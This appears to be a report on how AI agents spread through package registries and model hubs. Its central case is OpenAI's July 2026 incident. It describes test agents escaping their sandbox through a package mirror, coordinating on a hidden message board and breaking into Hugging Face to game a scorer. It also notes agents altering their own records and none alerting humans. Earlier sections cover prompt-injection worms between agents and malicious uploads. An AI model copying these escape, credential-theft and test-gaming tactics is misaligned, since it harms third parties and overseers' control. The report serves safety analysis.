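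The calculation also assumes that removing a package ends its part in the outbreak, but a worm already running on a developer's computer can keep publishing until the owner cancels the stolen tokens. Some versions make cancelling the tokens risky. The worm in the TanStack outbreak could delete a victim's files if it found that the stolen token no longer worked, and Antipov's *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (2026) reports a similar trap in October. Likhith advises victims of ChainDrop to remove the code that monitors the token before they cancel it.

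So far, registries and maintainers have brought every major outbreak under control within days. ChainDrop infected about 0.02% of npm's more than two million packages, but these included some of the most widely used, and the attackers may still hold unused tokens.

### What an AI agent would add

An AI agent would not make a package worm much faster. The TanStack attackers used ordinary software to publish 84 package versions in six minutes, while Guan and colleagues' AI-driven worm took about five days to reach half of a small network. Copying and publishing files are simple tasks, and running a model at each step would mostly slow them down.

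An AI agent would probably help more with starting an outbreak than with spreading it. People had to find the weaknesses in TanStack's build process and work out how to combine them. The keyv attacker had also studied how that project prepared its releases. An agent could do this kind of research on many projects at once, and Mythos 5 has already tried to talk a maintainer into accepting malicious code. More successful break-ins would lead to more outbreaks, even if each one grew no larger.

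An agent could also respond to defenders during an outbreak. The people behind Shai-Hulud took ten weeks to return with a version that was harder to detect. If an agent could change its approach in an hour, blocking known traces of a worm would delay it for much less time. In the calculation above, packages would then stay up longer and infect more others. Nobody appears to have documented an outbreak in which an AI agent did this.

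A model could also make better use of the secrets a worm steals. Existing worms collect huge numbers of them, and someone has to work out which ones give access to anything valuable. An agent could do this by reading a company's private code and documents, then save the most useful tokens for later.

Even an intelligent agent needs publishing rights to update packages. It can't use a token limited to one package to update others. If a release needs a person's approval, the agent has to deceive that person or take over another account. The registry can also delete a package, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

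The agent also needs a model to run on. The weights of Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in Palisade's demonstration, are more than 70,000 times as large as the main file of the ChainDrop worm, which is less than 1 MB. A package worm can't easily carry weights that large. It could download a model separately, but most developers' laptops couldn't run it.

The Nx attack suggests an easier method, which is to use AI tools that victims already have. Many more developers have such tools now than in August 2025. The tools also have access to the user's files, and the user pays for the subscription. ChainDrop didn't use these tools to make decisions, but it changed project settings so that opening an infected project in Claude Code or the code editor VS Code could restart the worm.

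But most of those tools depend on an AI company, which could notice thousands of similar requests and block them. Guan and colleagues' worm avoided this by running its own model.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A worm could also consist mostly of text. Many agents now run for weeks, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents. If one agent reads a malicious message, saves it and sends it on, the instructions can spread even though no model moves. The worm relies on the intelligence of agents that their owners have already set up.

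In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 2,250 trials of the real software on an isolated network, using five different models, and the attack succeeded in 63% of trials. In longer tests, it spread through a chain of up to five agents, although models tended to reword the instructions along the way, which eventually weakened them.

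At that rate, an infected agent that reached two others would infect about 1.3 of them on average, enough for the infection to grow. The success rate was 82% when the instructions arrived in an agent skill, an add-on of instructions and code from a shared marketplace. This route may have worked best because a skill normally contains instructions for the agent.

These rates apply to agents with default settings that share a channel with an infected one. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had switched on the controls that would break the cycle. OpenClaw could improve this most quickly by making the sandbox the default, much as npm did with its restrictions on install scripts, though some users would find their agents less useful.

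A different agent system might not be much safer. Zhang and colleagues got similar results on a second system after adapting their instructions to it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes instructions that passed through a three-step chain across different systems without being adapted. Zha and Wang tested three widely available systems but did not name them because the developers were still fixing the problems.

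Their proposed defence, RTW-A, tracks text that came from outsiders. An agent may save such text but can't read it back later in a setting where it could take risky actions. Zha and Wang proved mathematically that this stops the instructions from spreading through saved files, provided the system labels outside text correctly and keeps the label when an agent summarises it. In their tests, it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and still let the agents do their normal work. An agent's owner could get part of the benefit more simply by not letting an agent that reads strangers' messages publish packages.

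## Malicious models, datasets and agent skills found on public hubs

Harmful uploads on model hubs rely on people to find and choose to download them, unlike the npm worms, which copy themselves. Attackers therefore make the uploads look familiar and popular. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. Anyone who followed its instructions on a Windows computer ran a program that stole passwords.

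News reports about malicious uploads often fail to distinguish between people using a hub to spread malware, people using AI agents to do it for them, and agents doing it on their own initiative. We could learn much about AI escaping human control only from the last of these. Most known malicious uploads to hubs appear to be the work of people. In one campaign in November 2026, an agent did the work for a human operator.

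### The record since 2024

In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained working malicious code, mostly in the pickle format. One of them would have let an outsider control the computer that loaded it. It connected to an address on a South Korean research network, so the person who uploaded it may have been a researcher running an experiment.

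The table lists the main cases of 2026, with figures from Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* and *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (both 2026), and The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026).

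| Date in 2026 | Upload | Reach on record | What the attackers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 30 | Malicious agent skills on ClawHub | 575 skills | Passwords, control of computers, free computing power |
| May 7 | Fake OpenAI privacy filter | About 244,000 downloads, probably inflated | Passwords and cryptocurrency |
| November 22–27 | Five rigged "uncensored" models | 2,428 downloads | Passwords, cryptocurrency, control of computers |
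| November 24 | Fake models made by an ARTEX agent | No known victim | Secrets from servers that run AI models |
| Late November | Pages offering fake game cheats | 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces | Browser passwords and gaming accounts |

None of these figures measures how many people were harmed. A download may come from a security scanner or from a user who never opens the file, and a page may have had no visitors.

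### The fake privacy filter

OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter. The attackers published a fake version under the name Open-OSS and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. According to HiddenLayer, an AI security company, the only difference in the description was an instruction to download the whole folder and run a file in it by hand.

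That file first displayed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. On Windows, it then downloaded a second program that collected saved passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed silently. A safer weight format would not have helped, because the user was running a program, not just loading a model.

Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. The researchers told people who had already run it to wipe their computers and replace every password stored there.

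The attackers had probably been active for at least two weeks. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader, all uploaded by another account on April 24 under names based on well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The attackers' servers were also linked to an earlier malicious npm package, and the researchers think the same group may be operating across several open-source services.

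People used a hub to carry out this attack. No published evidence points to an AI agent, though an attacker could easily have had a model write some of the code.

### An npm package that stored its loot on Hugging Face

Another attacker in 2026 used both a package registry and a model hub. A malicious npm package downloaded malware from Hugging Face and later stored stolen files there. Because the attacker used the hub only for file storage, victims didn't need to be looking for an AI model.

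An attacker who uses Hugging Face to deliver a harmful program and collect stolen files doesn't need to run a server that defenders could recognise and block. Traffic to Hugging Face looks normal at an AI company, but most of the company's servers have no reason to upload anything there, so it could block uploads and still allow downloads. That would stop the stolen files from being uploaded, but the harmful program could still be downloaded.

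Of the cases here, this one is closest to the worry that an AI could send its weights to a hub. The malware used a hub to take files from someone else's computer, but the files were ordinary stolen data and a person had planned the theft.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for agent skills for OpenClaw, the system on which Zhang and colleagues tested their text-based worm.

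OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, whose title uses OpenClaw's former name, traces a first wave of malicious skills to January 27, 2026, when someone published a fake trading bot. Many skills in that wave targeted cryptocurrency traders. The researchers, who usually hunt for malware on npm and PyPI, found their first malicious skill within minutes. They saw no evidence that any security tool was checking uploads. Many of the skills showed their harmful commands in plain text in the opening paragraph.

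Acronis, another security company, published a larger count on April 30. Its researchers identified 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, as Cyber Security News reported. Two of those accounts had published 334 and 199 of them, or 93% of the total. Closing those two accounts early would have prevented most of these uploads, unless their owners had opened new ones.

The Next Web (2026) reported in May that a coordinated campaign had planted 341 malicious skills. This figure may well overlap with the previous count, so their sum could overstate the total. Some of the 341 stole login details, and others gave an outsider control of the machine or used it to mine cryptocurrency.

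SecurityWeek says the attacks Acronis found "do not compromise AI agents" but trick people into downloading harmful files. Acronis also warns of hidden instructions that an AI system may carry out without its user noticing. Both can happen on the same marketplace. For example, a person may install a skill advertised for trading cryptocurrency, and an agent may then read the skill and carry out its instructions.

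An agent that follows a malicious skill causes harm at the request of a stranger, not its owner. The ClawHub cases are therefore examples of people using hubs to spread malware. They also suggest that agents are useful targets for attackers, since an agent often has its owner's passwords and permission to run commands.

### Rigged models that were still online

On November 26, a security researcher who publishes as malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates, the short scripts that arrange a conversation before a model reads it, and found five malicious models from two accounts, according to ThreatRoundup.

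Two of the models were set up to begin every reply with a command that, if the user ran it, installed a program that spied on the computer, stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency. The other three, when used by a coding agent, would output instructions to download and run a script. Loading the files alone put nobody at risk. The attacks worked only if the user pasted the command or had given an agent permission to run commands, and many people do both.

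The scan found five models out of three million, but it checked for only one kind of attack and would have missed others, such as the fake privacy filter. All five models were still online the next day.

malspark's own headline speaks of more than 2,400 victims. That overstates what anyone knows. The first account accumulated 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and it added the harmful instructions only on November 26, four days after it created the repositories. People who downloaded those models earlier got the hidden program but nothing that would start it.

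All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning someone had removed their training to refuse certain requests. Large companies rarely publish such versions, so users get them from accounts they know nothing about. The first account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release soon. Presumably its owner wanted these repositories to be the first result when users searched for those models.

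### The agent that robbed itself

On November 24, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model. The files contained a program for stealing login secrets. Fourteen seconds after the upload, that program ran on the machine where it had been made and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face.

JFrog's researchers found leaked material that included an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of tasks, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of their report. The material came from an AI agent that was testing its own work. The agent was part of a hacking framework called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which its operator had bought through a reseller. Other leaked details showed that the agent was running a phishing server, which imitates a real website to collect passwords.

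The operator then put up nine test repositories and, five hours after the first model, published a second one under a new username. This "model" contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. The code looked for settings that seem to belong to one particular system for running AI models, so the operator may have had a specific target.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. These were the two fake models, the nine tests, and two repositories for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no sign that any outside victim's data had reached those last two.

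The attack would have failed on many machines. Part of the first model relied on old weaknesses that current versions of PyTorch and Hugging Face's software block by default. The rest worked only if the user had agreed to run the publisher's code. But a server that runs AI models may hold tokens for many other services, so one careless user with access to such a server could have exposed those services to the attacker.

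JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the fake models. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

### What ARTEX is for

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Criminals can also use it to attack systems without permission. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Some of these systems may belong to honest testers.

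Check Point's researchers watched attackers at work through the attackers' own control screens. They found that a person can set an objective and leave AI agents to look for weaknesses and exploit them to achieve it, often with very little human involvement.

ARTEX users vary considerably in skill. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) stresses that it automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six established groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China, and Onyx Sleet, which it links to North Korea. These groups could already hack and used ARTEX to speed up work such as exploring networks and attacking passwords.

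The Hugging Face campaign is therefore a case of a person using an agent, though it is less clear how much the person decided. The operator may have asked for fake models on Hugging Face, or may have asked only for stolen passwords and left the agent to choose the method. Even in the second case, someone had set up an attack tool and aimed it at other people's systems. The agent also published the operator's secrets, which the operator can't have wanted, but that looks like a mistake rather than a decision.

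GPT-5.4 has safeguards against this sort of request and often refused in Palisade's replication tests. But a request sent through a penetration-testing tool may look like authorised work, and the customer buys access through a reseller rather than directly from OpenAI. OpenAI could still cancel the key once it found out.

The campaign did little damage, but it is also the kind that researchers are most likely to recognise as an agent's work. JFrog could connect it to an agent because the agent had leaked its own records. A more careful agent's uploads would look like anyone else's, so agents may also be behind some of the other malicious uploads of 2026. Upload speed alone isn't enough to identify them. The people behind the fake game cheats created a new GitHub repository about every half minute for 11 hours, which an ordinary script can do.

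OpenAI's technical report on its July incident warns that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents. On a hub, that would let one person run many accounts and replace each fake as soon as staff removed it, whereas the ARTEX account took five hours to come back with a new model.

### Why popularity is weak evidence of safety

Few people can inspect the files they download, so they rely on popularity instead. If 244,000 people have downloaded a model and it is first on the trending list, they assume somebody would have noticed a problem.

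But downloads are easy to fake, because a script can fetch the same public file repeatedly. The fake privacy filter's total averages more than 13,500 downloads an hour, and HiddenLayer considers that total almost certainly inflated.

Likes are a little harder to fake because each one needs an account. The fake model had 667 likes. Of the accounts behind them, 504 had names made of a first name, a surname and digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits. Real people can have names like these too, but it would be very unusual for such accounts to make up 98% of a model's likes.

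GitHub's stars work like likes, and the game-cheat campaign shows how cheaply a group can produce them. If every account in a group gives a star to every other account's project, then the most they can produce is

stars = accounts × (accounts − 1)

According to The Hacker News, the 1,557 GitHub accounts in the campaign traded around 340,000 stars, or about 200 for each repository. If each account had one repository and starred all the others, they could have traded about 2.4 million, and doubling the number of accounts would roughly quadruple that maximum. They used only a seventh of it, perhaps because 1,500 stars would have looked odd on a repository with a few days' work in it.

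Faking popularity works because a trending list shows the model to people who weren't looking for it, and some of them download it. Their downloads are then counted with the fake ones. By the time the fake privacy filter was in first place, nobody looking at the page could have told how many of its downloads were genuine.

Even accurate download counts are less informative than they seem. People download a model before they know whether it is safe, and the count doesn't fall if they later discover that it isn't. Someone whose passwords have been stolen may never connect the theft with a model they tried last month. The count also combines all versions of a repository. The rigged models in November had been downloaded for days before their publisher added the harmful instructions.

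Attackers also fake other signs of trust. The Hugging Face pages for the game cheats belonged to 175 accounts, mostly created in 2025, and The Hacker News reports that the attackers seem to have hijacked some of them. An account's age is therefore weak evidence that it can be trusted. One download page had a badge listing clean results from 72 antivirus programs, but the badge was not based on any scan. The page also gave a correct checksum, a short code computed from a file, which only confirmed that visitors had received the file the attackers intended.

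GitHub had already removed an earlier wave of about 500 of the campaign's repositories. On December 1, both platforms were still investigating the rest.

A long record is more reliable, because an attacker would struggle to invent a year of written results from many independent users, and certainly couldn't do it in 18 hours. For a new model, it is safer to start from the developer's own website and follow its link to the hub, which would have led people to OpenAI's real Privacy Filter. This approach doesn't help with a model from an unknown account, where there may be no good substitute for reading the code or running it on a machine with nothing to steal.

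A coding agent that chooses the most downloaded package or skill can be misled by download counts, just as a person can, and may install its choice within seconds.

### Agents that did it unasked

The best evidence of agents publishing harmful files on their own initiative comes from package registries, not model hubs. Mythos 5 uploaded its package to the real PyPI, but its testers had given it a hacking task. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports researchers' claims that in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, with 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys. OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign. This case could be stronger evidence because, if both accounts are right, nobody had asked the agents for an attack of any kind.

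Before July, the closest known case to AI agents planting malware on Hugging Face was a web relay that OpenAI's agents set up with other people's tokens. The agents broke rules to do this, but the relay was not malware aimed at the hub's users.

The malicious uploads described here were meant to make money or steal secrets. None was designed to copy an AI model's weights or start a new copy of an agent on a victim's machine. An attacker could put a self-copying agent inside a fake model, but password-stealing malware makes money immediately.

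## How OpenAI's agents used a package mirror and Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They reached the internet through the package mirror that OpenAI had given them for installing software. They also used the mirror to exchange messages, and they later used Hugging Face to store stolen data and control the servers they had taken over.

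OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, although researchers say OpenAI's agents had already attacked the RubyGems registry in May.

### Notes on the mirror

The events began during training on May 8, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it couldn't do the task as written, but it kept trying. At one point it tried to make the package mirror fetch outside material for it. That failed, but in the process the agent happened to save a file on the mirror.

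Four days later, another agent was missing a file about proteins. It guessed that a different agent might have a copy and left a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, more agents found notes like this one and began posting their own on the mirror.

The agents did not have to break into anything to create it. OpenAI had given them all the same login for the mirror so that they could install packages, and that login also let them leave notes.

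By May 26, tips on the board had helped agents find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the mirror. On the same day, agents in an unrelated project got online through a different OpenAI service and set up their web relay on Hugging Face. Around that time, one OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and some of the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

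OpenAI's training had also encouraged this behaviour. The company trains some models to work in teams, using a tool for cooperating. It thinks the models generalised from this and looked for other ways to cooperate when they didn't have the tool. In some training tasks, cooperating in these other ways helped them score well, which made them more likely to do it again. During one training run for the main model in the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply.

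### The first takeover

On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a flaw in the mirror to turn their ordinary login into administrator access. Over the next eight days, they ran their own programs on the mirror and shared passwords and results on the message board.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

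The agents used the mirror so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. While repairing it, staff found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the mirror offline, reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the mirror's Artifactory software, and started a clean copy on July 6. They also removed the shared login from new tasks. The message board had disappeared with the old data, so the clean copy didn't have one.

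OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By then it had received three warnings in six weeks, and each time its staff had dealt with a technical fault or decided that the activity could continue. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led to a faster response. Someone who knew about all three might well have kept the tests off.

### A thousand agents find each other

Over the following days, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for several days. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a flag as proof.

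On July 8, agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt mirror. They also found new ways to leave messages there, using only the access they needed to install packages. The agent that started the main message board had spent seven hours exploring the mirror and decided that its task was impossible, so it asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its private reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

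These details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. It found that about 1,200 agents joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version.

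Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched joined the board, and those that did were mostly stuck. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

The agents organised themselves fairly well. One agent with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Agents named owners for shared projects, asked each other to wait before risky steps and allowed objections. By July 13, some were signing messages cryptographically because other agents had posted under the wrong name.

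These arrangements sometimes broke down. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause. Even so, METR thinks the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

On July 9, agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a more convenient internet connection than the mirror. The same day, they found a leaked login for an account at another online service, which OpenAI does not name, and began storing files there.

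The agents got into Hugging Face with leaked logins too. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' access tokens, which had been published by mistake in a public dataset on the site. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens, while METR mentions two. The tokens allowed their holder to upload files as well as read them, and the agent shared them on the board.

### The break-in

Early on July 11, an agent used this access to upload a specially made dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically open datasets to display their contents on the site, and when a server opened this one, it exposed login details for Hugging Face's own systems. The details were on the message board within half an hour. About 11 hours later, agents used another uploaded dataset to run commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time.

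News of the first success led most of the agents on the board to join the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from the company's log of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions.

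| Date | Logged actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and preparing outside it |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving between Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one of these servers to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also collected passwords for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

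At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main organisers. METR doesn't know why. Other agents continued the attack, joining Hugging Face's private network that night and downloading four private repositories of source code early on July 13. One also proposed a change to the company's private code, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs. Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day.

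Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications it hosts. It also checked the software packages and container images it publishes and found them clean. This is probably the most important fact about the attack for assessing the risk of AI spreading through repositories, because the agents had tokens that let them upload to other people's accounts and administrator access to parts of the service. If they had added malicious code to a few popular models, they could have reached many computers.

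The company published this finding on July 16, while it was investigating and before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's longer report in August describes agents placing their own files in public datasets, but not altering models that other people were using.

### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to find out whether the attackers had taken any of its data.

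OpenAI's own alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on July 19, for what looked like a separate problem. Agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra model, had found material that earlier agents had left on the mirror. They used it to regain administrator access and then moved into the company's research systems. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By about 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

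The most serious part of that intrusion therefore came after the first alert. The agents were easy to notice, as Cotra has pointed out, but OpenAI still took five and a half hours to start shutting them down.

On July 20, OpenAI staff going through the agents' files found login details for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's mirror and the agents' outside storage account in its own investigation, which left little doubt that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

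OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had not kept good records. A smaller victim might never have noticed the attack, or might have had no records to compare with OpenAI's files.

### Five uses for a repository

The agents used both the package mirror and the model hub in five ways, according to OpenAI and METR.

| Use | OpenAI's package mirror | Hugging Face |
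|---|---|---|
| Way out | Gave agents a route to the internet from May 26 | Hosted two small web relays in May |
| Meeting place | Held more than 70,000 messages and files in July | Held files that agents left for each other |
| Store for stolen data | Held keys that later agents found on July 19 | Held a private 16 MB archive in a public dataset |
| Relay for instructions | Carried assignments between agents | Carried commands to the hijacked servers |
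| Target | Agents took control in June and again on July 13 | Agents ran code on 41 servers and took four code repositories |

The agents put their commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and the hijacked Hugging Face servers collected them from there and uploaded the results. Like the npm malware that stored stolen files on the hub, this relay was hard to spot because connecting to Hugging Face doesn't look suspicious.

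The mirror also gave the agents a kind of shared memory. Each agent stopped when its budget ran out, but its notes, programs and stolen keys stayed where other agents could find them. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on July 19 ran on a different model from the agents that had left the keys. Shutting down one group of agents is therefore not enough if the next group can read its files.

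None of this took much storage space. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is a 731 MB private dataset, which agents brought into their sandbox through the mirror. The mirror could therefore carry more than short notes, but this is weak evidence that anyone could have moved a large model through it unnoticed. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is about 2,700 times as large as the dataset and would have to travel out of the sandbox.

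### The substituted container image

Agents also tried a supply chain attack inside OpenAI. The ExploitGym agents' targets ran from container images, which are software packages that a computer can use to start an isolated environment. OpenAI's systems fetched these images through the mirror.

From July 9, agents worked on replacing a trusted image on the mirror with one they controlled. They wanted their own targets to restart from the replacement, which they could break into easily. According to OpenAI, the agents stored their image under the trusted name, but there is no evidence that any other task fetched or ran it. METR saw agents try several ways of forcing their targets to restart from the mirror, but did not see any of these methods work.

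The agents were only trying to pass a test, but any other task at OpenAI that requested the trusted image might have received their version and run it automatically. In that respect the attack resembled a malicious release of a popular package, except that it would have affected OpenAI's own systems. A company that checks everything it downloads from the public internet could still miss a substitution like this one, because it happened on a server the company already trusted.

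On July 13, agents used a specially made Ruby package to take over the mirror itself. Package mirrors have to open and read the packages they store, much as Hugging Face's servers open datasets, so a malicious package can do harm before anyone installs it.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online, while the METR investigation concludes that most of the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

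Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the flags. But the research paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and would reject a correct one unless they had used the intended flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held details of the scorer, or records of earlier attempts that would show how it worked.

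METR had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60, and solutions or records for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also says the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might read an old solution to learn what the scorer accepted.

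In the blog post that accompanied its technical report, OpenAI comes closer to METR's view, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI and METR still differ, mostly in emphasis, but the difference affects the choice of remedy. A company can deal with agents that look for answers by hiding the answers better, but that wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate.

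OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and did not include the scorer the agents expected. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on July 8, so their attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

METR found that some agents also acted for the group's benefit, running experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. Organisers looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent was reluctant to lose its remaining budget, but wrote that fairness was a reason to go through with the experiment.

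OpenAI thinks the agents picked up goals from each other too easily. In one case, an agent paused because it doubted it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### What the agents knew

The agents understood that Hugging Face was off limits. METR found that many wrote this in their reasoning, and it found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

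A few agents held back. One recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. Claude Mythos 5 did not show similar restraint towards the GitHub maintainers in the British tests later that month.

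METR searched all the records it had and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone. OpenAI could fix the second problem fairly easily by giving every agent a way to report concerns, though this evidence suggests few would have used it.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models attack systems outside their task. In early experiments, the rate of such attacks fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it also means that OpenAI ran its most persistent model without a protection it already had.

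### What the outside investigators could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the independent investigation, spending six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they value at about $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first messages in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI had responded or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

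OpenAI was eventually more generous with records. It first provided about 285 agent transcripts, which covered about 30% of the activity connected with the attack. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited the team back and provided many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimate that these contain a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board in the week of the attack.

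Nobody could read all of this in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and describing bad behaviour too charitably. They did not catch any of them lying, but say they might have missed it. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered parts of their own records.

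OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that the report points out every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for setting restrictive terms for an independent review and then taking credit for it. The reader called for the kind of access that official investigators get after a plane crash. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

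The central facts are fairly well supported, because OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face each worked from different records and their accounts of the break-in agree on the main events. The evidence about motives is weakest, because outsiders depend on OpenAI's transcripts and on an AI model's reading of them.

### Did any agent try to copy itself?

OpenAI and METR describe agents that stole passwords, private data and source code to get a better test result. Neither organization reports that any agent tried to copy its own weights.

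This evidence is limited because none of the 12 searches METR ran across its full set of transcripts looked for attempts to copy weights. The searches looked for behaviour such as deceiving humans, attacking other targets and helping other agents. An attempt by hundreds of agents would surely have come up anyway, but one by a single agent might not have. The investigators also had no transcripts from July 19, when agents had the deepest access to OpenAI's systems.

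The agents had little reason to copy themselves, however. OpenAI was already running thousands of agents on the same model, so one that needed help could ask for it on the message board. An agent that was running out of time could leave its notes to another with the same task and a bigger budget. The agent that started the board did this, and its project continued without any weights leaving OpenAI.

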